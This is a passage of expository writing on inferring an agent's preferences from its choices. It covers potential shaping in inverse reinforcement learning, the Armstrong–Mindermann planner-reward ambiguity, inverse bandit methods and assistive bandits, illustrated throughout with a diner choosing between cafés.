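The ambiguities described so far involved a few particular diners, but theorists have also worked out how much ambiguity there is in general. They assume the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including the exact probability of every choice, so watching for longer would add nothing. What the observer can then infer depends on how much they already know about the agent's beliefs and planning.

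### When the observer knows how the agent plans

Inference is easiest when the agent plans well, follows the softmax rule, and has beliefs and a discount factor that the observer knows. Even then, the observer can't fully determine the rewards.

Write r(s, a) for the immediate reward of option a in situation s, and β for the discount factor. The long-run value of the option is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)],

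where s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of being in it, and E averages over the situations that might come next. With α at 1, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(Q). V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all the options in s.

Rawat and Rust note that the choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the options' long-run values. As in the models used to measure discounting, the observer can't tell how much of each difference comes from today's reward. An agent whose choices never varied would reveal even less, because the observer would learn only which option was best.

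Many different rewards produce the same differences in long-run value. Pick any number Φ(s) for each situation and change the rewards to

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)].

Machine-learning researchers call this potential shaping. On average, what the formula subtracts today cancels what it adds tomorrow. Over the agent's whole future, only the Φ of its starting situation is left, which the agent can't change.

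To check that softmax choices stay the same, suppose that every V(s) rises by Φ(s). The new long-run value of an option is then

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)] + β E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

Every option in s gains the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. V(s) also rises by Φ(s), as we supposed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, completes the proof by showing that each set of rewards has only one consistent set of long-run values.

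No other change to the rewards leaves the policy the same. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of an option's probability is Q − V. If two sets of rewards give the same policy, their Qs must therefore differ by the same amount as their Vs, and that amount depends only on the situation. Writing it as Φ(s) and subtracting one equation for Q from the other gives the shaping formula. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to infinitely many situations and options, where the rewards can also differ in cases that have probability zero.

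### Salads and burgers

Skalse and Abate's choice between a salad and a burger is an example of potential shaping. To apply the formula, suppose that the diner wakes up fresh after a salad and sluggish after a burger. As before, she gives each day half the weight of the previous one, and a burger is worth 1.5.

Either the taste of salad is worth 1 to her, or every fresh day is worth 2. Setting Φ to 2 for fresh days and 0 for sluggish ones turns the first set of rewards into the second.

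| Today she is | She eats | Reward if she likes the taste | Added by shaping | Reward if she likes feeling fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | salad | 1 | 2 − 1 | 2 |
| Fresh | burger | 1.5 | 2 − 0 | 3.5 |
| Sluggish | salad | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Sluggish | burger | 1.5 | 0 − 0 | 1.5 |

Either way, the burger wins by 0.5 once she has counted the effect on tomorrow, so she eats it 62% of the time.

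Now suppose she starts sleeping so well that she wakes up fresh whatever she eats. If she likes the taste of salad, she still chooses the burger 62% of the time. If she only wanted to feel fresh, the salad has lost its one advantage and she chooses the burger 82% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that fit behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences. Watching her before and after the change would tell these two explanations apart.

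An observer can predict some choices without knowing which explanation is right. If the burger's price rises enough to make it worth 1 less to her, both explanations predict that she will choose it 38% of the time.

### A greedy agent that copies any planner

Setting Φ(s) to −V(s) removes any need to plan. The new reward for each option is then Q − V, the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-probability reward to represent the whole family of rewards that fit a policy.

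For the diner, this gives a reward of −0.47 for a burger and −0.97 for a salad. The exponentials of these rewards are her choice probabilities, which add up to 1, so V is log 1 = 0 in every situation. Her choice today therefore has no effect on the value of tomorrow, and she would choose the same way with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.

A greedy agent with suitable rewards can copy any softmax planner exactly. This also covers agents that explore, if the description of a situation includes everything the agent has seen so far. For example, a diner who crosses the street to learn about the cook would behave in the same way as a greedy diner who enjoys first visits. As Abbring and Daljord noted, for each discount factor, some set of utilities fits the choices. The log-probability reward fits them for every discount factor.

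### Whims, variety and mistakes

Softmax choice is also ambiguous because the formula doesn't explain why the agent's choices vary. Economists usually assume that each option gets a small random bonus every day, known to the agent but not the observer. Many machine-learning researchers assume instead that the agent values being unpredictable. Kang proves that these two models predict exactly the same behaviour when their settings match. Rawat and Rust also describe an inverse reinforcement learning method that treats variation as error.

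Suppose the diner likes the taste of salad, so that every day is the same to her. All three models then predict that she eats the burger 62% of the time, but they have different implications for whether someone should stop her from ordering salads. A rule of burgers every day would make her worse off by about 0.47 a day if she orders salads when she is in the mood for them, or if she values variety. If her salads are mistakes, the rule would make her better off by about 0.19 a day.

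### When beliefs and discounting are also unknown

So far the observer has known what the agent believes and how much it cares about the future. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the observer has to infer these as well. With |S| situations and |A| options in each, they count

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

unknown numbers, made up of the discount factor, the rewards, and the agent's probabilities for where each option leads. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. With ten situations and two options, the observer has 10 numbers from which to work out 211.

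This count is rough. It treats all 200 of the agent's probabilities as free, although the probabilities for each option must add up to 1. Allowing for this leaves 180 free probabilities and 191 unknowns. It also leaves out one reward in each situation, which the observer is assumed to know already, and including those rewards would bring the total to 201. Either way, the unknowns far outnumber the observed numbers, and the gap widens quickly as situations are added. With a hundred situations, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 20,101 unknowns and 100 observed numbers.

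A shortage of data doesn't by itself show which quantities are uncertain, because the policy might still determine some of them. Under rational expectations, for example, the observer can estimate the agent's probabilities by recording what happens after each choice. That leaves 10 observed numbers and 11 unknowns, the extra one being the discount factor.

Without these assumptions, there are more possible explanations for the salad. The diner may value a fresh day at 4 but think that a salad has only a 50% chance of making her fresh. Or she may value a fresh day at 4 and be sure that salads work, but give tomorrow only a quarter of the weight she gives today. In both cases she counts the salad's benefit as 1, as before. The table gives the percentage of days on which she would choose the burger under each explanation.

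| Why she sometimes eats salad | Now | The burger is worth 1 less | The salad's benefit comes a day later | She learns that salads always work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the taste | 62 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| Likes feeling fresh | 62 | 38 | 73 | 62 |
| Loves feeling fresh but doubts the salad | 62 | 38 | 73 | 38 |
| Loves feeling fresh but cares little about tomorrow | 62 | 38 | 78 | 62 |

A nutritionist who wanted her to eat more salad would need to know which row was right, because evidence that salads work would change her behaviour in only one of them.

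### When the planner is unknown

All of these explanations assume that the diner is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their planner can be any rule and includes the agent's beliefs, so pessimism and greediness are both features of the planner.

They also let the observer know what the agent would do in every possible situation, including after any history of experience. Watching the agent in a new environment can't help, because the observer can already predict what it would do there.

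Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The policy also rules out few planners, since it excludes only those that can't produce it for any reward.

For example, suppose an observer is unsure about a diner's planner. The diner either likes or dislikes fish, and she can either go to the fish restaurant or stay away. There are four possible planners.

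| Planner | If she likes fish | If she dislikes fish |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she likes | goes | stays |
| Does what she dislikes | stays | goes |
| Always goes | goes | goes |
| Always stays | stays | stays |

She stays away. Two of the four planners would keep her away if she liked fish, and two would if she disliked it, so an observer who thinks all four are equally likely learns nothing about whether she likes fish. The same is true with any number of rewards and policies, because each reward leads to the observed policy under the same share of all possible planners.

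In their result about dogmatic priors, Leike and Hutter varied only what the agent believes. Armstrong and Mindermann go further by also allowing planners that don't try to do well.

### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple combinations of planner and reward that fit any policy. One pairs a planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero for everything. On this explanation, the diner doesn't care about anything and would behave the same way if she did.

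Another explanation combines a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for doing anything else. The explorer crosses the street on the first day and then eats wherever the food is better. Her reward is therefore 1 for crossing on the first day, and after that 1 for going back across the street if the cook is good or to her old café if the cook is bad. A greedy planner with these rewards makes all the same choices without any interest in information.

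The log-probability reward does the same for noisy agents. Under either kind of reward, every agent looks greedy, whether or not it explores, and its behaviour cannot be improved. An adviser who used the greedy explanation could only tell the diner to carry on as she was, even if she was missing food she would love.

The remaining combination reverses both parts of the greedy explanation. In this explanation, the diner gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so every choice she makes is a mistake.

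The same reversal works for any explanation, including the correct one. The explorer expects 7.24 from trying the fish and 6.00 from staying at her old café, and she picks the higher figure. A diner with the opposite tastes would expect −7.24 and −6.00, and would also try the fish if her planner picked the lower figure. An adviser who believed the reversed explanation would look for the food the explorer likes least.

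Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of manipulative advertising to show why such ambiguities matter in practice. A system shows people an advert and they buy the product. The buyers may be rational and want the product once they have seen the advert, or the advert may have made them act against their preferences. Both explanations fit everything people do with and without the advert. A system that assumes buyers are rational will count successful manipulation as helping them.

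### How much bad advice could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly an adviser could do. Suppose the adviser chooses between two cafés for the diner on each of ten days, and each lunch is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst choices can leave her at most 20 worse off than the best. The theorem implies that, whatever the adviser chooses, she could have preferences under which those choices leave her at least 10 worse off than the best ones, which is half the maximum.

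To see why, take any preferences and their opposite. Under the original preferences, let B be the value of the best plan, W the value of the worst and A the value of the adviser's plan. The diner loses B − A by following the advice. If her preferences are reversed, the worst plan becomes the best and is worth −W, while the adviser's plan is worth −A, so she loses A − W. The two losses add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of B − W or more. For some preferences B − W is 20, so one of the losses is at least 10.

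The diner's behaviour fits both the original preferences and the reversed ones, so the adviser can't rule out whichever would make the advice worse. Choosing between the two cafés by coin toss each day would limit her average loss to 10. Even an adviser who knew everything she would ever do could not guarantee a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case, and it includes preferences that hardly anyone has. An adviser who treats some preferences and planners as unlikely can expect to do much better.

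### Does simplicity help?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the planner that ignores all rewards, even though that planner seems contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

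Any program that describes a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three explanations that always fit. If these steps add at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the simplest explanation of the policy. Reversing the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra instructions, so the true explanation and its opposite have nearly the same length.

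An explanation can be nearly as simple as the simplest one and still be much less probable. Observers who turn simplicity into probability usually halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. The greedy explanation would be clearly more probable than the true one only if the true one were much longer than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, but present this as a conjecture.

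They support the conjecture partly by pointing to how complicated human irrationality is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person's planner would have to describe details like these correctly. But the person's behaviour is just as complicated, since it includes the effects of those biases. The shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might contain the person's wants and a way of acting on them. In that case the true explanation could be the simplest, and the three contrived ones would be slightly longer.

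A better argument for the conjecture is that the true explanation contains information that is hard to extract from behaviour, namely how far each choice falls short of the best one for that person. If no short program can calculate this from the policy, the true explanation must be longer than the policy. Philosophers and economists have long looked for such a method without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann count as evidence but not proof.

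Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single 0 and all the others are extremely long. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps described above are short. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In most of science the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually rule out false theories that the language favoured. Here every explanation fits all the behaviour that could ever be observed, so more data cannot remove an initial advantage.

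Physicists seem to face a similar problem, since any history of the universe fits a "law" that simply lists everything that happens. They succeed by looking for simple laws, which they can test on experiments they haven't done yet. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy has no new behaviour on which to test a proposed reward, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in any experiment.

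Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward doesn't rule it out either, since its reward is always zero. Requiring a simple planner favours the greedy explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but would still allow a mixture that ignores rewards in some situations and is greedy in the rest.

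Even if the conjecture about the true explanation turns out to be false, the problem of reversal would remain, because "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are about equally long in any ordinary programming language. Simplicity therefore gives an observer little reason to think that the diner likes the food she chooses.

### Why people agree about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when others are acting against their own interests, and their judgements often agree. Hardly anyone suspects a friend of trying to eat the worst food in town, and Evans and colleagues' subjects gave similar explanations of why Alice ended up in the doughnut shop. This looks like evidence that people can infer preferences from behaviour after all.

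Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people infer the same preferences from behaviour that fits any preferences, they must have started with similar assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions". In the fish example, suppose an observer gives a 70% chance to the planner that does what the diner likes and 10% to each of the others. When the diner stays away, the observer becomes 80% sure that she dislikes fish. A second observer who starts with the same assumptions will agree, but only because of those assumptions.

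This reply explains the agreement, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are wrong. People also have some evidence that doesn't come from watching others, since they know what it is like to want something and fail to get it. But they still have to assume that other people are like them. The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

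The theorem covers only what an agent does, so evidence about how it reaches its decisions could still help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two programs that play poker for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in the hand if the chance is good, because Alice wants money. The other estimates it from her opponent Bob's manner and stays in if the chance is poor, because Alice wants to charm him by letting him win. In the hand they describe, both programs stay in. Someone who read the code could tell which program was playing for money, as long as the variable called "probability of winning" really represented that probability.

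## Watching an agent while it learns

Few observers can read the code behind a decision, but they can sometimes watch an agent while it is still learning. Suppose two diners both end up eating at the old café every day. An observer who arrived after both had settled would see no difference between them, but one who had watched from the start would know that the first gave up on the new café after five visits and the second after fifty. If both needed equally strong evidence before giving up, the first diner probably found the new café much worse, because a big difference shows up in fewer visits.

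Watching an agent learn doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an agent's policy already includes how it responds to every experience. The inference works only if the observer is right to assume that both diners needed the same weight of evidence. Every method of inferring preferences from learning needs a similar assumption about how the agent learns.

### Working backwards from the last visit

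Guo, Agrawal and colleagues call this the inverse bandit problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2022). The observer sees which options a learner picks in a bandit problem, and in what order, but not the rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change the learner's choices, so the observer tries to infer only how far each option falls short of the best one.

Suppose a diner has 1,000 lunches ahead of her and scores each one from 0 to 1. She alternates between two cafés, keeps an average score for each, and drops one for good when its average falls far enough behind. Under a standard rule called successive elimination, she gives each average a margin of error of

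√(2 ln T / n),

where T is the total number of lunches and n is the number of visits she has made to each café. She drops a café when its average is two margins behind.

If she drops the new café after 100 visits to each, its average must be about 0.74 behind, but if she drops it after 400 visits to each, the gap is only about 0.37. The observer can calculate this without knowing what she thought of any lunch. The gap was smaller than two margins one round earlier and is at least two margins now, so it must be very close to two margins.

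Many learners never permanently drop an option. Under the "upper confidence bound" rule, the diner adds each café's margin to its average and goes wherever the total is higher. The observer looks for her last visit to the worse café before she returned to the better one. Just before that visit the worse café had the higher total, and soon afterwards the better café did, so the two totals must have been nearly equal. The gap between the averages is then about the same as the gap between the margins. If she had visited the worse café 60 times and the better one 800 times, the margins would be 0.48 and 0.13, so the worse café's average would be about 0.35 lower.

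### More exploration, better estimates

These estimates can't be more accurate than the diner's own averages. After 100 visits, an average of scores between 0 and 1 can easily be off by 0.05, and she needs four times as many visits to halve that error. Guo and colleagues prove that for both rules the observer's error shrinks almost as fast as the error in her averages. So someone who sees only where she eats can make estimates nearly as accurate as someone who sees every score.

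They also prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. Take a bandit problem with yes-or-no rewards and averages between 1/4 and 3/4. For each option that isn't the best, there is another bandit problem such that, in at least one of the two, the observer's expected error about that option is at least

(1/16) × min(1, 1/√E[n]),

where E[n] is the number of times the learner is expected to choose the option in the original problem. With 100 expected visits, this comes to about 0.006. The 1/16 makes the limit a loose one, and what matters is the square root, which no cleverness on the observer's part can remove.

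If the diner never crosses the street, E[n] is 0 and the limit stays at 1/16 however long the observer watches. Methods that learn from exploration give no information about the greedy diner, the pessimist or the lukewarm diner, because none of them explores.

A learner gives up some enjoyment when she explores in ways that help the observer. If lunch at the worse café is worth 0.2 points less, she loses 20 points over 100 visits there and 80 over 400. She would have to give up four times as much enjoyment to halve the observer's error. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two options, where the average squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the learner's loss.

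One practical use is learning from the records of old experiments. Engineers looking for the best way to charge a battery may let a bandit algorithm choose which charging method to test next. Guo and colleagues simulated such a search among 20 methods, using battery lifetimes based on laboratory data and physical models. They estimated the battery lifetime under each method from the order of the tests alone, and the estimates improved as the record grew. In another test, one method gave similar lifetimes at low and high temperatures, but they could estimate its lifetime better at low temperatures. The other methods' lifetimes were closer to it there, so the algorithm kept testing it for longer.

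### Learners who give little away

Some sensible learners reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. Suppose the diner chooses at random for her first 100 lunches, then spends the other 900 at whichever café has the better average. With this strategy, called explore-then-commit, the average loss per lunch shrinks towards zero as the number of lunches grows. But she stops exploring on day 100 whether the cafés differ by 0.05 or by 0.5, so her final choice shows which café did better but its timing doesn't show by how much.

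Many good learners choose an inferior option about c × ln T / gap² times, so an observer who doesn't know the diner's exact rule has to assume a value for c to estimate the gap from her visits. But c differs between learners, and even between options for the same learner. For example, a diner who wants margins twice as wide will make four times as many visits before she drops a café. If the observer uses the value of c that suits ordinary margins, the inferred gap will be half the true one, and a longer record won't correct the error.

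Counting visits is enough to rank the options. According to Guo and colleagues, an observer who also knows the form of the diner's rule, but not how wide she makes her margins, can work out every gap up to a common scale. For example, the observer could tell that the second café is twice as far behind the best as the third is, but not whether either gap is large enough to matter.

### Recovering what the learner believes

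For most good learners, the number of visits to a worse option grows only with the logarithm of the length of the record. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that the limit on the observer's error therefore falls very slowly. Halving that limit would require extending a record of 1,000 lunches to a trillion.

They therefore try to recover what the learner currently believes about the average rewards, rather than the true averages. A diner who had two unlucky lunches at the new café may believe it is much worse than it is, and her choices follow from that belief.

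Their method applies to learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on their beliefs. For each option a, the learner has an estimated average μ_a and a spread σ_a, which is the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it. In one version of the model, she chooses option a with probability

q_a = Φ((μ_a − κ)/σ_a),

where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as before. This is the probability she gives to the option's true average being above a threshold κ, and κ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

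The observer inverts the formula to infer the agent's estimates from its choices. Suppose a diner goes to the old café with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.2. On the bell curve, 0.8 corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold and 0.2 to 0.84 below it. If her spread is 0.1 for the old café and 0.3 for the new one, her estimate for the old café is 0.084 above the threshold and her estimate for the new one is 0.252 below it. She believes the old café is better by about 0.34. If both spreads are 0.1, the same choices imply a gap of only about 0.17.

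The observer can't see these spreads, but can calculate them from the number of visits and an assumption about her prior beliefs. Suppose her enjoyment varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and she has made 99 visits to the old café and 10 to the new one. If she started with a spread of 1 for each, her spreads are now 0.1 and 0.3. Another observer might assume she already had an opinion of the new café as firm as if she had visited it 90 times. After her 10 actual visits, her spread for the new café would then be 0.1 too. The two observers have watched the same lunches, but one infers a gap twice as large as the other's.

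Smaller mistakes about the prior matter less. Petriconi and colleagues ran simulations in which the observer misjudged the variance of one prior by a factor of up to four. The errors in the inferred gaps were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gained experience.

Even an accurate figure for the gap doesn't show whether she doubts the cook or dislikes fish.

### Why the method fails once the learner settles

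With spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, raising the probability of the old café from 80% to 81% changes the inferred gap by less than 0.02, but raising it from 98.9% to 99.9% changes the gap by 0.32. So when a learner has nearly settled, a small error in the observer's estimate of her probabilities causes a large error in the inferred gap. If she goes to the old café every day in the record, the observer will estimate the probability at 100%, and the formula gives an infinite gap.

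Petriconi and colleagues deal with this by using only choices in which the learner picked something other than her usual option and had a reasonable chance of picking either. In their main comparison of different learners, each of the two options had to have a probability of at least 40%, which would rule out the diner who splits her lunches 80 to 20. The share of usable choices rose while the learners were exploring, then fell towards zero as they settled.

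The probabilities are also hard to estimate, since one lunch can't show that a diner had an 80% chance of choosing it. If she revises her beliefs after every lunch, the probability may change each time. Petriconi and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by simulating learners who update their beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. They also tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates every time, but they have no proof that this is accurate.

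In the simulations, an observer who knew the exact probabilities and the learner's exact rule recovered the learner's beliefs perfectly. When the learner used a different rule, the observer made errors even with exact probabilities. With two or four options, these errors were smaller for Thompson sampling, which closely resembles the assumed rule, than for two less similar methods. With eight options, the average error over the whole record looked very small, but Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading this as success, because hardly any choices were usable and the average counts the rest as having no error.

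### How much the observer must know

The same 80–20 split implies very different gaps under different ideas of how the diner chooses.

| How the observer thinks she chooses | Spread for old café | Spread for new café | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Threshold rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
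| Softmax with α = 10 | not used | not used | 0.14 |
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.2 | not used | not used | anything above 0 |

The last row is the most troubling. On 20% of days, an ε-greedy diner goes to the café she thinks is worse, no matter how much worse, so her choices show only which café she thinks is better.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer while knowing very little about the learner. They first assume only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time. This covers both successive elimination and explore-then-commit. Whatever method the observer uses to estimate the rewards, there is some no-regret learner for which the estimates stay wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink.

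The observer can still learn which option is best, simply by guessing each time that it is the learner's latest choice. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 greater than the learner's.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which lets them infer more. If the learner follows the softmax rule and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth fast enough, the observer can recover the size of the gaps between rewards from how often she has chosen each option. With α at 1, a long record split 73% to 27% implies a gap of about 1. Her early choices reflect mistaken estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. The method requires the value of α, and it depends on the learner never settling on one option. In this example, she keeps choosing the worse café 27% of the time even after she knows it is worse, which would be strange if she were only exploring.

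An observer who knows how a learner changes its behaviour can also infer rewards from the size of the changes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) watched a simulated agent learn to cross a grid of 49 squares. After each step, the agent adjusted its policy's settings in proportion to the reward it had just received. The researchers treated these settings as hidden and estimated them by fitting a policy to each batch of 15 attempts.

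From the first 750 of 5,000 attempts, they could start to tell which squares were rewarding. They then used the whole record to estimate the rewards and trained a new agent on the estimates. It scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for an agent trained on the true rewards. But they assumed the observer knew the agent's learning rate, which sets how far a given reward moves the settings. An observer who thought the rate was twice as high would infer rewards half as large. The result also depended somewhat on the observer's model of the agent's neural network. The score dropped to 46.9 when the model used a network twice as wide as the agent's, but a network 1.5 times as wide did not lower it.

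Psychologists who run bandit experiments have an easier task because they record the rewards as well as the choices, but they too have to assume a learning rule. In the basic model that Zhu and colleagues describe, a person's expectation for every option starts at zero by convention, so the model can't represent someone who expects less from one untried option than from another. A researcher who fitted it to the pessimist would have to explain in some other way why she avoids the fish.

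### Recommending things to someone who is still exploring

Companies that recommend films or restaurants have to learn about people who may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a system that suggests one option at a time and sees only whether the user accepts it. The user learns from the options she accepts. She rejects an option only when even an optimistic estimate of its value is no higher than a cautious estimate of some other option's value.

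Under this rule, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. The user may accept an option because she likes it or because she is still unsure about it, but she rejects it only when she has evidence against it. A run of bad luck can still lead her to reject an option by mistake, so the system has to let her gain experience before it relies on her rejections.

This makes learning slower. If the system could see how much she enjoyed each option, the number of suggestions needed to find her favourite would grow with log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of getting it wrong. When it sees only acceptances and rejections, the number grows with 1/δ. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1% would roughly double the number of suggestions in the first case and multiply it by ten in the second. Yao and colleagues prove that no system can avoid this slowdown in their model.

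*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) uses a more flexible model, in which the user adds a bonus for exploration to her estimate of each option's value. One parameter describes how quickly she learns and another how strongly she explores, so the model also covers people who explore far more than a standard algorithm would.

The user in Yao and colleagues' model never turns down something new, because she has no evidence that it is worse. This assumption makes a refusal easy to interpret, but it excludes anyone who would refuse a café they hadn't tried. A system built on it would mistake the pessimist's low expectations for bad experiences.

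### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a helper that can overrule the person it is watching. In each round, the person asks for an option, the helper decides which one she gets, and she finds out how good it is. The helper sees what she asks for but never how much she enjoys what she gets.

If a person already knows what she likes and only occasionally makes a mistake, the helper can just give her whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss then stays below a fixed amount, however long they interact.

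The same strategy can go badly wrong with a greedy learner. Suppose a diner knows that her old café is worth 0.6 and tries a new one that is better on average. Her first lunch there is bad, so she asks for the old café the next day. Once the helper also settles on the old café, she never gets to try the new one again. The helper treats each repeated request as further evidence that she prefers the old café, even though all the requests result from one bad lunch.

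A better helper would sometimes take her to each café regardless of what she asked for, but less and less often over time. Her averages would then become accurate. As long as she asked most often for the café with the best average, the helper could follow her requests on the other days and end up taking her to the best one.

Chan and colleagues also measured how much harm a wrong assumption does. They simulated people choosing 50 times among four options, each giving a reward of either 1 or 0, and trained a separate helper for each kind of person. They then paired the helpers with kinds of people they weren't trained for. The table gives the average change in total reward compared with having no helper.

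| Simulated person | Helper trained for this person | Helper trained for a mostly greedy learner | Helper trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy learner | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Noisy learner with a bonus for uncertainty | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
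| Near-optimal planner | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |
| Already knows, with occasional slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

A helper that treats a mostly greedy learner as someone who already knows her preferences does about 6.1 points worse than a helper with the right model of her. Treating someone who knows her preferences as a mostly greedy learner lowers performance by only about 1.2 points, so a designer who isn't sure which kind of person the helper will meet has good reason to assume a learner. The kind of learner matters too, because the mostly greedy learner did worse with a helper trained on any other kind of learner than with no helper at all. The near-optimal planner did worse with a helper than alone, even when the helper had the right model of her. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since an ideal helper could always have done as well as she did alone by copying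 her requests.

The wrong assumption distorts the observer's beliefs as well as the helper's actions. In another test, an observer watched five choices and updated its beliefs about how often each option gave a reward. With three of the five kinds of learner, an observer that assumed the person already knew these rates usually gave less weight to the true rates than it had before watching. For the mostly greedy learner, its typical weight on the true rates fell by about 20%, while an observer with the right model raised it by about 60%.

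The person who gained the most from help used a poor strategy. She stayed with an option after it paid and switched at random after it didn't, so alone she would never have settled on any option, even the best one. But the helper could infer from each request whether the previous option had paid. Chan and colleagues prove that with such a person an ideal helper can do as well as if it saw every reward. In the simulations, the pair fell 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without a helper. With the helper that assumed she already knew, the pair's shortfall was about twice as large.

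All of these people were simple programs, and real people may learn by rules that none of the helpers had trained for.

Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the helper either chooses for the person or lets her choose, and learns about her only when she chooses. The helper for someone who already knows what the options are like had no reason to choose for her until it had watched her. The helper for a learner first picked each option equally often so that she could find out what they were like, then let her choose for a while, and finally kept to what seemed to be her favourite. With such a helper, a diner who would never have crossed the street by herself would eat a few lunches at the fish restaurant before anyone tried to infer her tastes from her choices.

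## Observations that separate the explanations

A helper can change what a diner knows by taking her to the fish restaurant. An observer who can't choose her lunches can still change her circumstances and watch what she does. Two such changes are enough to distinguish the greedy diner, the pessimist and the lukewarm diner, who all refuse the fish when they have ten lunches left.

In one town, each of them stays for a hundred lunches instead of ten. In another, they stay for the usual ten, but a critic they trust completely tells them on the first day that the cook is good.

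| Diner | Stays for a hundred lunches | Hears that the cook is good |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | keeps to her usual café | switches |
| Pessimist | tries the fish | switches |
| Lukewarm | keeps to her usual café | keeps to her usual café |

Over a hundred lunches, the pessimist expects 63.5 from trying the fish and 60 from staying away, so she tries it. The other two don't, because the greedy diner still considers only today's lunch and the lukewarm diner prefers her usual lunch even to good fish. Once the critic has removed all doubt about the cook, the greedy diner and the pessimist switch, since the fish is worth 1 to them and the usual lunch 0.6. The lukewarm diner stays with her usual lunch because the fish is worth only 0.5 to her.

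This works so neatly because there are only three candidates. Another pessimist might give the cook a 1% chance. She refuses the fish even with a hundred lunches ahead of her and switches when she hears from the critic, so she gives the same two answers as the greedy diner. By the rule for a first visit, a diner who plans ahead and values good fish at 1 tries it only if

N > 1.5(1 − q)/q.

She needs 149 lunches if q is 0.01 and about 1,500 if q is 0.001. A sufficiently pessimistic diner will refuse however long the stay is, and so will look greedy. A diner who is both greedy and pessimistic also gives the same answers as the greedy diner.

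### A longer stay

A longer stay distinguishes diners who take their later lunches into account from those who don't, as in the Horizon task. But it still doesn't distinguish the greedy diner from one who gives each lunch half the weight of the one before.

The diner also has to know how long she is staying. If her employer tells only the observer about the hundred lunches, a pessimistic diner will refuse and look greedy.

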